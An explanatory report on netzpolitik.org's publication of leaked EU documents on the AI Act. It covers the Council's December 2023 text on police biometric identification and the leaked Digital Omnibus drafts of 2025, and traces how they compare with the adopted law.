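# netzpolitik.org's publication of leaked AI Act drafts and negotiating documents

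## What is netzpolitik.org, and why does it publish leaked EU documents?

netzpolitik.org is a German news site, based in Berlin, that covers digital rights: state surveillance, data protection and the laws that govern the internet. It often obtains internal government documents through leaks, and it puts many of them online in full, next to its articles about them. Some of these papers concern the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The EU institutions negotiated that law largely behind closed doors, and they reopened it in 2025 and 2026 with a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. In both rounds the site released drafts and negotiating papers that the institutions had not published.

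Markus Beckedahl started the site in the early 2000s and at first ran it on the side. By 2016 it employed six people and also had volunteer writers, according to the Luxembourg magazine forum (2016). Beckedahl told the magazine that four fifths of the site's income came from donations and the rest from advertising and job notices, and that it would take no money from the state. The site now says it is funded almost entirely by readers' donations. Beckedahl has since left, after about twenty years.

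*netzpolitik.org in English* states, "We see ourselves as a journalistic website, but we are not neutral," and declares a commitment to digital freedom rights and to putting them into political practice. In the 2016 interview, Beckedahl called objective reporting an illusion. He said the site followed the German press code but wrote from the standpoint of digital civil rights, did not feel bound to include every side in every article, and deliberately mixed opinion with news.

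Beckedahl also argued that reporters who depend on advertising can write about politics only once something has happened, such as a vote, while donations let his newsroom follow a law through the whole process, starting long before the vote. Such early coverage requires internal documents, and the site has published Council working documents on the digital euro and on "chat control", a plan to scan private messages for child abuse material. Because the newsroom admits to taking sides, publishing the documents also lets readers check its articles against the source.

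### The treason investigation of 2015

The site's practice of publishing original documents once led to a criminal investigation. On 25 February 2015 it published an article on a secret budget plan of the Federal Office for the Protection of the Constitution, Germany's domestic intelligence service. The plan set aside 2.75 million euros for, among other things, the mass collection of data from social networks. On 15 April a second article described a new unit for internet surveillance. The head of the service, Hans-Georg Maaßen, filed criminal complaints. According to the Bundestag's *Strafrecht und Pressefreiheit*, a set of questions from the Green group to the government, the federal prosecutor opened an investigation on 13 May. The suspects were Beckedahl, the reporter Andre Meister and an "unknown" party, meaning their source. Biselli's *Suspicion of Treason* reproduced the prosecutor's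 letter and promised that the site would carry on "complete with original documents". Treason carries at least a year in prison, and German prosecutors had last used the charge against journalists in the *Spiegel* affair of 1962.

The case collapsed within days of becoming public. About 2,500 people demonstrated in Berlin. The federal prosecutor, Harald Range, accused the justice minister of political interference and lost his post the same day (Blätter für deutsche und internationale Politik, 2015). On 10 August, Range's office closed the investigation of the two journalists. In *Verfahrenseinstellung gegen netzpolitik.org war überfällig*, the Social Democrats' legal spokesman, Fechner (2015), said that the published material was not a state secret and that the journalists had shown no criminal intent. Supporters had sent more than 100,000 euros in ten days, which paid for a larger newsroom,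 according to the trade magazine Journalist (2018). Because the case never reached trial, no court ruled on the publications. Ten years later, Beckedahl said in heise online's *Missing link* that he regretted losing the chance to prove the pair's innocence.

The affair therefore strengthened the site but did not settle the law. A treason charge over the AI Act papers is unlikely, because the offence requires a state secret and a risk of serious harm to Germany's external security. The rule on breaches of official secrecy is more relevant. According to the Greens' paper, German law has since 2012 exempted journalists from punishment for certain acts of assistance in such a breach. An official who hands over a document cannot rely on this exemption.

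### How an EU law is made, and which papers are public

Three institutions make most EU laws. The Commission, the EU's executive, writes the proposal. The directly elected Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must then both approve the same text. For the AI Act, this took a little over three years.

One Commission department drafts a bill and the others comment on it. The commissioners then adopt and publish the proposal, as they did with the AI Act in April 2021. In the Council, a working group of national officials goes through the bill article by article. The government that holds the Council's rotating presidency circulates a redraft, known as a compromise text, and the other governments send written comments. The presidency keeps redrafting until enough governments accept the text, and ambassadors or ministers confirm it as the Council's position.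 Meanwhile, in the Parliament, a lead member called the rapporteur negotiates with "shadow" rapporteurs from the other political groups. A committee votes on the amendments, and the full Parliament normally makes the final decision on its position.

The two positions usually conflict, and the treaties provide up to three readings to reconcile them. Negotiators seldom need all three, because they meet in trilogues, which are closed, informal meetings of representatives of the Parliament, the Council and the Commission. They work from a four-column table that shows the Commission's proposal, the Parliament's position, the Council's position, and either the provisional compromise or the Council presidency's first reaction to the Parliament's position. In *De Capitani v Parliament* (2018), the General Court of the European Union recorded the Parliament's estimate that 70 to 80 per cent of EU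 laws came out of a trilogue. The court also found that the Parliament and the Council mostly adopt the agreed text without substantial change.

A trilogue deal can consist of political decisions with little finished wording. Officials then write the articles and recitals (the numbered explanations at the start of an EU law), and lawyers check the text in all the official languages before the formal votes. The AI Act's negotiators announced their deal in December 2023, Parliament and the Council voted in the spring of 2024, and the law entered into force on 1 August 2024.

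| Stage | What the public can normally read | What normally stays inside |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal | The adopted proposal and its explanatory memorandum | Earlier drafts; comments from other Commission departments |
| Council position | The position as adopted | Many compromise texts; governments' written comments; national reports of the meetings |
| Parliament position | Draft report, amendments, results of votes | Drafts that pass between the political groups |
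| Trilogue | Press statements; the first three columns, in substance | The fourth column, unless someone requests it and obtains it |
| Technical drafting | The final compromise text, once negotiators release it | Working versions |
| Formal votes | The text put to the vote, the result, the published law | Little of substance |

The site's AI Act releases, among them a Council text of December 2023 and drafts of the Digital Omnibus, belong in the right-hand column.

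### The rules on access

Anyone can request a paper from that column. Regulation 1049/2001 gives the public a right of access, "as wide as possible", to the documents of all three institutions, and it calls for still wider access when they are making law. The most relevant exception here is Article 4(3), under which an institution must refuse to release a document about a matter it has not yet decided if disclosure would "seriously undermine" its decision-making, unless an overriding public interest favours release.

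The courts read that exception narrowly. The institution must explain how disclosing the particular document would specifically and actually cause harm, and the risk must be reasonably foreseeable and "not purely hypothetical". The institution does not have to prove that the harm will occur, but it must point to something tangible.

Many Council papers are also marked LIMITE, which restricts their distribution but is separate from the EU's security classifications, such as "confidential" or "secret". Officials who receive such a paper may not pass it to the public on their own authority. The marking does not decide a request for access, because the Council must still apply the test in the regulation.

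Emilio De Capitani, a former Parliament official, tested how far the right applies to trilogues. In April 2015 he asked the Parliament for the tables from ongoing negotiations, and later narrowed the request to justice, policing and data protection. The Parliament found seven tables, released five in full and withheld the fourth column of the other two, which concerned the EU police agency Europol. The Council and the Commission joined the case on the Parliament's side and asked for a general presumption of secrecy, which would have let an institution withhold the fourth column of any table from ongoing negotiations without examining what was in it.

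On 22 March 2018 the General Court rejected that presumption and annulled the refusal. It held that trilogue tables are part of the legislative process. EU courts had until then accepted such presumptions only for files from administrative or court proceedings. The transparency group Access Info (2018) welcomed the ruling. However, the ruling concerns requests for particular documents and does not require institutions to publish tables as the talks go on. The judges also said that institutions may still refuse access in "duly justified cases". De Capitani was dissatisfied with how the institutions complied and decided to sue again, according to Agence Europe's *Mr De Capitani to bring new case on access to documents*.

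The timing shows that a legal right of access can come too late for someone who wants to influence a bill. The Parliament put the two Europol tables in its public register only after a further request in October 2016, when the law was finished. The judgment came almost three years after the first request. De Capitani told the judges that trilogues lasted seven to twelve months on average, and nobody contradicted him.

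Some Council papers on the revision of the AI Act can be read today without a leak. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), working document WK 3257/2026, contains the written comments of 21 governments on the presidency's second compromise text. It is openly available on the Council's document server, although its cover is still marked LIMITE and describes the paper as meant "for a specific community of recipients". The comments show which governments took each position, which an adopted law does not record. Ireland backed a new ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. Finland opposed adding any new prohibition because it might delay the amendments until just before August 2026. Belgium supported the aim of the ban but insisted that it must not delay the other amendments.

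It is less clear when the Council released the paper to the public. The cover is dated 5 March 2026, one week after the deadline for comments, but that is when the Council's secretariat circulated the paper to the delegations. The cover gives no public release date, so the fact that the paper is available now does not prove that an outsider could have read it in March, while the governments were still bargaining.

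### The dispute over secrecy

The Parliament made a serious argument to the court for closed negotiations. Compromise requires concessions from each side, and negotiators offer them more easily when they can still withdraw them. If the fourth column became public during the talks, national authorities and interest groups would press the rapporteur, who would have to decide too early where to yield. The Council presidency would share less with the Parliament's team. Negotiators also treat nothing as agreed until everything is agreed, so publishing one provisional article could upset a bargain that depends on several others. The public might also hold an institution to wording that it had only been trying out.

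The Council paper of March 2026 gives that last worry some support. Germany called its views preliminary, and Estonia, whose government had not yet settled its mandate, called its own "initial thoughts". A headline presenting either as the country's position would have misled readers.

The court reasoned that people understand a proposal may change, and that an applicant who asks for a table from ongoing talks knows its contents are provisional. It also found that public pressure was not in itself a ground for secrecy, because legislators answer to the public for what they do. The judges relied on their finding that the chambers mostly adopt the trilogue deal as it stands, so citizens who first see it afterwards can no longer affect it. They considered commenting on a provisional text part of citizens' democratic rights. The legal blog EU Law Analysis (2018) made the same point more sharply,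 writing that the trilogue is a key moment in lawmaking and is "absolutely foreclosed to EU citizens and civil society".

In principle, the case for openness seems stronger, at least for a law that decides when the police may scan faces in public. But the judgment is only limited evidence that publicity does not spoil compromises. The judges found that the Parliament had produced no tangible evidence of harm, not that disclosure is harmless, and the dispute concerned two tables that dealt largely with the organisation of an agency and left several cells empty. They also noted that negotiators can talk freely before any wording goes into the fourth column. That protects the room for compromise, but it also suggests that the real bargaining could move to those earlier talks if the tables were routinely published.

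When a document is leaked, nobody weighs whether a particular page would damage the talks, and the public gets it while it can still make a difference. The leaker chooses which document to release and when, perhaps because their side is losing the internal argument. Publishing the document in full lets readers judge it, but they can't judge what the source held back.

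## What did the documents show about police use of biometrics in the original AI Act?

Software can recognise people in public places live, as they pass a camera, or afterwards, in stored recordings. The AI Act calls the first "real-time" remote biometric identification and the second "post" identification, which German papers often call "retrograde". Whether the police may use either was among the most disputed questions in the negotiations. Parliament wanted broad bans, and the governments in the Council wanted exceptions.

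Two leaked papers show how governments argued. Digitalcourage, a civil rights group from Bielefeld, published Germany's written position from November 2022. netzpolitik.org published a text the Council presented in the final trilogue in December 2023, apparently the only document from the original negotiations the site released in full.

### Germany's position in 2022 and 2023

The Social Democrats, Greens and Free Democrats (FDP) formed a German government in December 2021. Their coalition agreement rejected the capture of biometric data for surveillance and said that European law should rule out biometric recognition in public spaces. The *Offener Brief*, an open letter from the civil rights group Humanistische Union, later quoted both clauses.

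In comments due on 2 September 2022, the German government (2022) held back its view on biometric identification because "final discussions are still ongoing". In its paper of 8 November, it said it would support a ban on live identification, but that EU law must not exclude retrograde identification, for instance when investigators evaluate evidence.

In epicenter.works' *Biometrische Überwachung im öffentlich zugänglichen Raum* (2022), an open letter to the government with the same date, 24 organisations listed four gaps in the Council's draft ban. The ban covered only live identification, bound only law enforcement and had many exceptions, and a government could avoid the Act by invoking national security. The groups asked Germany to press for a ban without loopholes. In its paper, the government instead defended limiting the ban to live identification.

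The German tech site Basic Thinking wrote in January 2023 that Digitalcourage had the paper and had released it. *In Brussels, governments and parliament discuss a law on artificial intelligence* (2023), an article of 10 January, gives the day of release as Monday, which was 9 January. Euractiv, a Brussels news outlet, had separately obtained comments that Germany submitted in October and repeated in November, according to its *Tech Brief* (2023). The paper is almost certainly genuine, because the Council of the EU's *Statement by Germany* (2022), an official note for the minutes, refers to Germany's "written comments of 8 November 2022".

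Germany's comments were less favorable to surveillance than the passage on stored footage suggests. Germany wanted to ban AI that replaces judges in assessing whether someone will commit or repeat a crime, and to stop authorities from using lie detectors and emotion recognition, according to Biometric Update's *Germany positioned to dig heels in over EU’s AI Act, biometrics use*. It also wanted to ban scoring debtors and people who claim social housing. Euractiv described Germany's position as much closer to Parliament's than the Council's text was.

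But Germany had also asked for looser requirements for police, migration and border authorities, as AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin non-profit that studies automated decision-making, complained. Germany had proposed a separate law for public authorities' use of AI, which AlgorithmWatch concluded was no longer meant to protect fundamental rights.

Digitalcourage accused the government of breaking its coalition promise. Germany's federal government denied this in its reply to a question from the Left party's group in the Bundestag (Bundesregierung, 2023). It said that the coalition agreement rejected biometric capture for surveillance purposes, and that Germany had only opposed a ban on retrospective identification in EU law. Any use by German authorities would still need a legal basis compatible with the constitution.

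That reply is weak because it ignores the clause about European law. The coalition had promised to seek an EU ban on biometric recognition in public spaces, and Germany was now arguing against part of such a ban. The government could have argued that searching a recording at a police station isn't recognition "in public spaces", but it didn't.

### The Council text of December 2023

A year later the negotiators had two large disputes to settle. France, Germany and Italy wanted fewer rules for foundation models, the large general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, that other products run on. France and Germany argued that the Act would hurt domestic companies such as the French start-up Mistral, according to IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*. The negotiators apparently resolved that dispute in their first sitting. The second dispute, over the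 bans and the exceptions for police, took longer, and they reached a deal on 8 December after more than 30 hours of talks.

Maximilian Henning published the Council's text in full on netzpolitik.org later that month, in *Die Wunschliste der Mitgliedstaaten* and an English version, *The Member States' Wish List*. The political deal was already done, so publication could not affect it, but officials had not finished the legal wording, and readers could still compare the Council's text with the wording they produced. The published text has no cover page, date or document number, so readers have to rely on netzpolitik.org's statement that the Council presented it during the trilogue.

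Most of the text concerns Article 5, which lists the uses of AI that the Act bans. Parliament had wanted to ban live identification, sorting people by sensitive traits without their consent, and emotion recognition in almost all settings. It also wanted to require a judge's authorisation for searches of stored footage. The table compares the Council's text with the adopted Act, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2024).

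| Subject | Council text, December 2023 | Adopted Act |
|---|---|---|
| National security | Leaves national security to the member states; excludes AI used exclusively for military or defence purposes | Also excludes AI used exclusively for national security (Article 2(3)) |
| Biometric categorisation | Bans sorting people by race, political opinion, union membership, belief or sexual orientation, unless the trait has a direct link with a specific crime or threat | Drops the exception for crimes and threats, but does not cover the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric data, or the categorising of such data in law enforcement (Article 5(1)(g)) |
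| Emotion recognition | Bans it at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons | The same (Article 5(1)(f)) |
| Predictive policing | Bans putting a person under investigation solely because of a prediction, without reasonable suspicion and without a meaningful human assessment | Bans predicting that a person will offend solely from profiling or personality traits (Article 5(1)(d)) |
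| Stored footage | No ban and no approval; users notify two authorities | Police request judicial or administrative approval beforehand or within 48 hours, except for the first identification of a potential suspect (Article 26(10)) |
| Live identification: approval | A judicial authority | A judicial authority or an independent administrative authority (Article 5(3)) |
| Live identification: urgent cases | Police may start first and request approval within 48 hours | Police may start first and request approval within 24 hours (Article 5(3)) |
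| Live identification: offences | 19 entries, with a maximum sentence of at least four years | 16 entries, with the same threshold (Annex II) |

The Council made its largest concession on biometric categorisation. The exception it wanted would have let police sort people by religion or politics during investigations. A drafting note gave the example of "religiously and politically motivated crimes". Henning wrote that, according to first reports, Parliament had prevailed on this point, and the text of the Act largely confirms this. However, the Act's exception for law enforcement is short and vague, and it may still allow police to do some of this sorting with biometric data they already hold.

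The Council's wording on emotion recognition survived almost unchanged. Police and border guards may therefore use such systems, subject to the duties for high-risk AI, although many researchers doubt that the technology works. Germany asked in 2022 for the authorities to be barred from using it, but did not succeed. The leaked text also proposed deleting the separate high-risk entries for lie detectors, on the grounds that the entry on emotion recognition already covered them, but the Act keeps those entries.

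The Council's ban on predictive policing would have covered very little, because it applied only if a prediction was the sole basis for an investigation, there was no reasonable suspicion, and no human had meaningfully assessed the result. An officer's review could have been enough to make the practice legal. The adopted ban applies earlier, to the prediction itself, but still permits software that helps officers assess a person's involvement in a crime based on verifiable facts.

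The Act is stricter than the leaked text on live identification. It halves the time for a late request and removes computer crime, arson and trafficking in cultural goods from the list of offences. The Council's text allowed police to locate "a natural person" for a criminal investigation, which could include a witness, while the Act requires that the person be a suspect. In an emergency, the Council would have let police postpone their assessment of the effects on fundamental rights, but the Act lets them postpone only the registration of the system in an EU database.

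The Act is looser about who gives permission, allowing an independent administrative body to do so instead of a court. Under both texts, police may use live identification only if their country has passed a law allowing it.

The leaked text set a 48-hour approval deadline for live identification. The Act instead applies that deadline to identification from stored footage, for which the Council had wanted to require no approval.

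The leaked Council text protected member states' powers over national security, but it explicitly exempted only military and defence systems. The adopted Act also exempts systems used exclusively for national security, no matter who uses them, including private companies working for a government.

### Was it a wish list?

Henning's title implies that the governments wanted every line of the text. The German article introduces the text as a list of changes the Council demanded. The English one calls it "the proposed text that Council presented during the trilogue", which describes the contents more accurately.

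The document is headed "Prohibitions – final deal", so it was probably a package that the Council hoped Parliament would accept. Labels in brackets show where many passages came from. Of the 15 entries in the list of high-risk uses, seven are labelled "draft agreement", others are based on the Commission's text, and one comes from a Parliament proposal. Only two are marked as deletions that the Council alone proposed, and the Council got both. They cover software that searches large data sets for hidden patterns in crime and software that checks travel documents.

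The list of offences was already a concession. It is labelled a "proposal of reduction of crimes from the JHA list", where JHA stands for justice and home affairs. Recital 33 of the Act traces the final list to the 32 offences in the 2002 EU law on the European arrest warrant. The Council had therefore probably cut the list from 32 offences to 19 before the last round of bargaining reduced it to 16.

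"Wish list" fits the passages on categorisation, predictive policing and stored footage much better. They are not marked as agreed, and on categorisation and stored footage the Council plainly contradicted Parliament. But a Council text does not show what each government wanted. Austria had criticised the exceptions for live identification in a position paper to the Council, according to epicenter.works' *Keine Überwachung durch KI*.

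Parliament's side was not united either. Citing Euractiv, Henning reported that the liberal negotiator Dragoș Tudorache and Iratxe García Pérez, the leader of the Social Democrats in Parliament, seemed to have supported the Council's demands for a time. García Pérez's party governed Spain, which then held the Council presidency. Brando Benifei, the Social Democrats' chief negotiator on the Act, opposed the demands, and Parliament's team eventually agreed on a counter-list with more bans.

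### AlgorithmWatch's reaction and the drafting after the deal

Angela Müller, head of policy at AlgorithmWatch, told Henning that the member states seemed to have supported "some of the most foolish systems" imaginable. In her view, Parliament had taken a clear stand against systems incompatible with fundamental rights, while the governments followed another agenda. She acknowledged that the deal contained more bans than the Commission's proposal, but saw loopholes in it. Her criticism of the Council is fair for the exception on categorisation but less fair for the whole text, because negotiators from both sides had already provisionally accepted many of the passages.

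Matthias Spielkamp, AlgorithmWatch's director, said that officials would settle some questions only during the technical drafting. The rule on stored footage soon proved to be one of them. Henning had described a compromise that would let police search recordings for people convicted or suspected of a serious crime, and had added that what this meant was still open.

Svenja Hahn, a German MEP from the FDP who had taken part in the negotiations, said in January 2024 that the drafters had changed the deal. She said the negotiators had agreed to require court approval and a strictly defined list of crimes. The text that the Council had drafted by 22 December weakened both conditions, according to Biometric Update's *AI Act facial recognition loopholes are an ‘attack on civil rights’*. In *EU*, an article for the magazine of the retailer Galaxus, Bodoky (2024) wrote that the new version dropped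 the list of offences, let police seek approval up to 48 hours after starting a search, and required no approval to identify a potential suspect for the first time.

Hahn told netzpolitik.org that police could now use facial recognition to pursue even minor offences. Ella Jakubowska of the digital rights network EDRi said a country could use it to enforce its own criminal laws, such as Poland's abortion law. Netzpolitik.org does not seem to have published this draft itself. Bodoky's picture of the leaked pages came from the website of Patrick Breyer, a Pirate Party MEP. Euractiv released a near-final version of the whole Act later in January.

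The adopted Act supports Hahn's account of the outcome. Article 26(10) refers to "a criminal offence" without requiring it to be serious, and contains no list of offences. No agreed wording from 8 December is public, so it is harder to tell whether the drafters broke the deal or filled in something the negotiators had left vague. The Act also gives more protection than the Council's text of that month, which would have required only a notification. The Act forbids untargeted searches with no link to a crime, a threat of one or a missing person.

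Critics also doubted that the distinction between live and stored footage would work in practice. Hahn warned that police might treat a recording as stored after only a few minutes. A paper on the Bundestag's website makes the same point about livestreams, which anyone can capture and analyse after a short delay. Recital 95 of the Act says that the rules for stored footage should not be used to get around the limits on live identification, but it sets no interval in minutes or hours.

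Table.Media's *AI Act* (2024) reported that the FDP was resisting the biometric rules in mid-January. This threatened the whole law because the FDP was part of the German government and could have kept Germany from voting for it. The FDP then dropped its objections, and Germany announced its support shortly before the governments voted on 2 February, according to Agence Europe's *Germany announces support for agreement on AI Act*. The concessions that the FDP's digital minister, Volker Wissing, claimed to have won were for small and medium-sized companies.

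Parliament approved the Act on 13 March 2024. The same day, AlgorithmWatch's *Offener Brief* (2024) urged members of the Bundestag to ban all remote biometric identification in Germany, live or from recordings. The Act allows such a ban because member states may adopt stricter rules than the EU's. The Council text that netzpolitik.org had published in December already allowed stricter national rules on identification from stored footage.

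## What did the documents show about the plan to loosen the AI Act?

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but most of its duties were to start later, in stages. Before the duties for high-risk systems began, the Commission prepared the Digital Omnibus, a package of two bills amending the EU's digital laws, one on data law and one on the AI Act. In November 2025, shortly before the Commission presented them, netzpolitik.org published a working draft of each. The AI draft would have reduced paperwork, required fewer entries in a public register and given the Commission more power. It apparently did not yet include what became the best-known part of the reform, a firm delay of the high-risk duties.

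### The release in November 2025

Both drafts were online by 12 November, a week before the official proposal. *Digital Omnibus* (Bodoky, 2025) reported that day that netzpolitik.org had already published them. The release may have come a few days earlier, because the law firm CMS described a leaked AI draft on 10 November without naming its source. heise online's *EU wants to weaken GDPR* credits netzpolitik.org with publishing the drafts, and datenrecht.ch, a Swiss site on data law, names it as the source, but neither gives the release date or a version number.

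The drafts were unfinished. According to IAPP, both contained notes that the Commission's internal services still had to complete or approve some parts.

netzpolitik.org was not the first to report the plans. Briefly's *EU's leaked GDPR, AI reforms slated by privacy activists* credits that to MLex, a news service that covers regulation. What netzpolitik.org added was the text itself, which anyone could now read and compare with the official version.

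### What the AI draft would have changed

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark what their systems produce in a way that software can detect, for example with a watermark hidden in an image. This requirement was due to take effect on 2 August 2026. The draft would have given providers with systems already on the market another year to add the marking and delayed penalties until 2 August 2027, according to CMS's *EU’s ‘Digital Omnibus on AI’ points to pragmatic fixes* (2025).

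In the draft, the Commission also proposed extending the Act's concessions for small and medium-sized enterprises to "small mid-caps". Small and medium-sized enterprises have fewer than 250 employees under EU law, and CMS describes small mid-caps as companies with roughly 250 to 749. These companies could have used simpler quality management and a shorter form for their technical documentation, which certification bodies would have had to accept. This would have saved them money, but a provider's size is a poor guide to how many people its product affects. For example, a company with 600 employees can sell recruitment software to thousands of employers.

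In a less conspicuous change, the draft reduced the registration duties for some AI systems that providers consider exempt from the high-risk rules, datenrecht.ch reported. The Act lists sensitive fields, such as hiring, education and policing, in which AI systems normally count as high-risk. A provider may conclude that its system is exempt because it performs only a narrow or procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents. Under the 2024 Act, the provider must record its reasons and still enter the system in an EU database. Without an entry, outsiders would find it much harder to learn that a company had exempted itself, and a regulator would have less reason to check its reasoning. An open letter on the website of Digitale Gesellschaft (2025), a German digital rights group, also discussed the register.

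An important change in one leaked draft was that providers would no longer have to register their decision on whether a system is high-risk. Euronews' *France, Germany support simplification push for digital rules* (2025) described the draft as replacing a national authority's assessment with the company's own, which is misleading because the 2024 Act already left the initial assessment to the provider.

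The Commission also planned to supervise more AI systems itself. National authorities enforce most of the Act, while the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, oversees general-purpose models. Under the draft, the Office would have supervised AI systems whose provider had developed the underlying model, such as a chatbot run by the company that trained its model. The 2024 Act had already given the Office some powers over these. The Office would also have supervised AI systems within very large online platforms and search engines (those with more than 45 million users in the EU). The Commission would have set the procedures for enforcement and tested certain high-risk systems before they went on sale.

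heise online judged that the very large platforms would benefit most from this arrangement. They would certainly have found it easier to deal with one supervisor than with authorities in many countries. But it is not clear that the supervision would have been weaker. A central office can build up expertise that a small country's authority lacks, although the same institution would then have been enforcing the rules and proposing to relax them.

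Several smaller changes concerned testing and training:

- **Checks for bias:** Providers and users of AI systems could have processed sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, solely to find and correct bias. A company can hardly tell whether its software disadvantages an ethnic group if it doesn't know who belongs to that group. The 2024 Act already allowed this in a narrower form, for providers of high-risk systems.
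- **Supervised testing:** The AI Office could have run an EU-wide "sandbox", in which companies try out systems under a regulator's supervision, alongside the national ones.
- **Overlapping laws:** A product that met the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, would have counted as meeting the matching security requirements of the AI Act.
- **AI literacy:** The Commission and the member states would have taken on responsibility for people's knowledge of AI, which the 2024 Act had placed on companies.

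### The deadline for high-risk systems

High-risk systems include software that screens job applicants or assesses loan requests. Under the 2024 Act, the duties for listed uses such as these were to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027, according to Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2025). Companies usually show that they comply by following technical standards, but the standards were late. Some in industry and government therefore wanted to postpone the duties, or "stop the clock".

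On 10 November, Table.Media's *Digital Omnibus* (2025) reported that the draft would merge data laws but would not postpone the AI rules. A CMS summary published the same day mentions extra time only for marking AI content. But datenrecht.ch, working from the documents on netzpolitik.org, listed "a possible adjustment" of the deadlines to allow for delays in the standards and in naming national authorities.

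These accounts are consistent if the draft mentioned a delay as an option but set no new dates. This is an inference, though such an open option would be unsurprising in a text that still contained internal notes. On this reading, Table.Media's report does not prove that the Commission had decided against a delay.

By 18 November, the day before the official proposal, another draft had leaked. Euronews reported that this one did contain the delay, moving the start of the high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2027 because of the difficulties with standards. Euronews did not name who had released the draft, and nothing connects it with netzpolitik.org. The Commission either settled on the dates in the days after the first leak or had chosen them earlier and kept them out of the working text.

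At a summit in Berlin that day, the German and French digital ministers, Karsten Wildberger and Anne Le Hénanff, both publicly supported delaying the deadline. Le Hénanff said the Act came with "too many uncertainties".

The official proposal of 19 November tied the start of the duties to the readiness of standards and other guidance, but set final dates after which the duties would apply regardless. According to CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI* (2025), these dates were 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products. The delay could therefore last up to 16 months for the listed uses and 12 months for products.

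The proposal could not change the law without the agreement of Parliament and the Council. Osborne Clarke's *Digital Omnibus package*, which has a timeline from February 2026, warned that the old date of 2 August 2026 would still apply to the listed uses unless the two agreed quickly. Their talks collapsed at the end of April in a dispute over industrial AI already covered by other safety laws. They reached a deal on the night before 7 May, according to Glismann and Köver (2026) in *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie*.

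Under the deal, the duties start on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The Commission had proposed these as the latest possible dates and would have allowed an earlier start if the standards were ready. The deal gives companies the full delay and fixed dates to plan around. People whom such systems assess must wait until then for the Act's protections, even if the standards are finished sooner.

### From the leaked draft to the adopted law

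Osborne Clarke judged that the official texts "do not significantly deviate" from the leaked ones. For the AI bill, that is broadly right about smaller companies and the AI Office, but less so about timing. The official proposal included a long delay for high-risk systems, which the draft of early November apparently lacked. The Commission had also cut the extra time for marking AI content from one year to six months. Providers would have until 2 February 2027, and only for systems on the market before 2 August 2026, according to SCL's *European Commission issues much anticipated Digital Omnibus* (2025).

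The proposal would also have removed companies' obligation to ensure AI literacy, according to Wired-Gov's *EU simplification agenda* (2025).

Parliament and the Council then made larger changes. The table tracks four points from the 2024 Act to the May 2026 deal, which is the basis for the adopted amendments.

| Subject | 2024 Act | Leaked draft, November 2025 | Official proposal, 19 November 2025 | Deal of May 2026 |
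|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duties for listed high-risk uses | From 2 August 2026 | Apparently no new date | Once standards are ready, at the latest 2 December 2027 | From 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in products | From 2 August 2027 | Apparently no new date | Once standards are ready, at the latest 2 August 2028 | From 2 August 2028 |
| Registering systems that providers consider exempt | Required | Duties reduced | Duty removed | Required |
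| AI tools for making sexual deepfakes | No specific ban | No ban | No ban | Banned |

Registration is the clearest case of the legislators rejecting a proposal that the leaked draft had revealed. Glismann and Köver reported that, under the deal, providers must in principle still enter a system in the EU database even if they believe it is not high-risk.

The ban on tools for making sexual deepfakes (fake sexual images or videos of real people) had a different origin. Early in 2026, users of the chatbot Grok created millions of such images within a few days without the consent of the people shown. Parliament called for a ban at the end of March, and negotiators then settled the wording in the trilogue. The deal prohibits putting tools on the market that depict an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexual acts, without consent. The ban also covers material showing the sexual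 abuse of children.

EU law already required member states to punish people who spread sexual deepfakes if this is likely to cause serious harm. The new ban applies to companies that offer the tools. Ana Ornelas of the European Sex Workers' Rights Alliance criticised the ban's limit to "identifiable" people, which could create loopholes in enforcement, according to Glismann and Köver.

The deal also limits the AI Act where an industry's safety rules contain comparable requirements for AI, and it makes a special arrangement for machinery. It apparently lets the Commission exempt more systems later without a new law. The European consumer organisation BEUC objected that this weakened consumer protection.

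The postponement was in place by the end of July. Bergt (2026) reported in *Neue Regeln für künstliche Intelligenz* that further parts of the Act would take effect in early August, but that important rules had been postponed. The article's headline mentioned watermarks for AI images.

### The data draft and the German paper

The other draft concerned several data-sharing laws and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It would affect what AI companies may do with personal data, though it did not amend the AI Act. Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal basis to use personal data, for example consent or "legitimate interest". To rely on legitimate interest, the company must weigh its own interests against the rights of the people whose data it uses.

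The Commission wanted to let companies train AI on personal data on the basis of legitimate interest, so they often would not have needed consent. Companies would still have had to weigh their interests against those of the people affected, but they would have done so themselves, and most people would never have learned the result. Heise online noted that the EU's data protection authorities had warned a year earlier that legitimate interest was no cure-all.

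The draft would also have narrowed the special protection for sensitive data to information that directly reveals a person's health, political opinions or sexual orientation. Traits that can only be inferred by comparing or combining other data would have lost that protection. Bodoky gave the example of a person who often likes a party's posts on Instagram, which may suggest their political opinions. The change matters for AI because software can infer such traits about millions of people from ordinary data. Genetic and biometric data would have kept their strict protection.

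Before presenting the Digital Omnibus, the Commission received a paper from the German government titled "German proposal for simplification of the GDPR", which netzpolitik.org published on 23 October 2025. Frankfurt School (2026), citing the package's impact assessment, wrote that the paper had contributed to the package. This is good evidence that Germany influenced the package, but it does not show which clauses came from Germany. The paper concerned data protection, so it should not be treated as a German position on the AI Act.

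Unlike the AI amendments, the data bill is still under negotiation. On 21 October 2026, the governments agreed on a position that would open personal data to AI training, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026). Earlier that month, the groups in Parliament were still far apart, according to an article in netzpolitik.org's collection *Digitaler Omnibus*.

### Other documents since August 2024

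The two Commission drafts and the German paper are the only documents from this period that other sources clearly trace to a release by netzpolitik.org. Germany's digital ministry also sent the Commission a position paper on the omnibus, according to Heuking's *Digital Omnibus* (2025), but nothing shows that the site published it or early drafts of Germany's law for carrying out the AI Act. The government's bill for that law was public by the time the Bundestag scheduled a debate on it for 11 June 2026, according to Hausding's *Abstimmung über die Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026).

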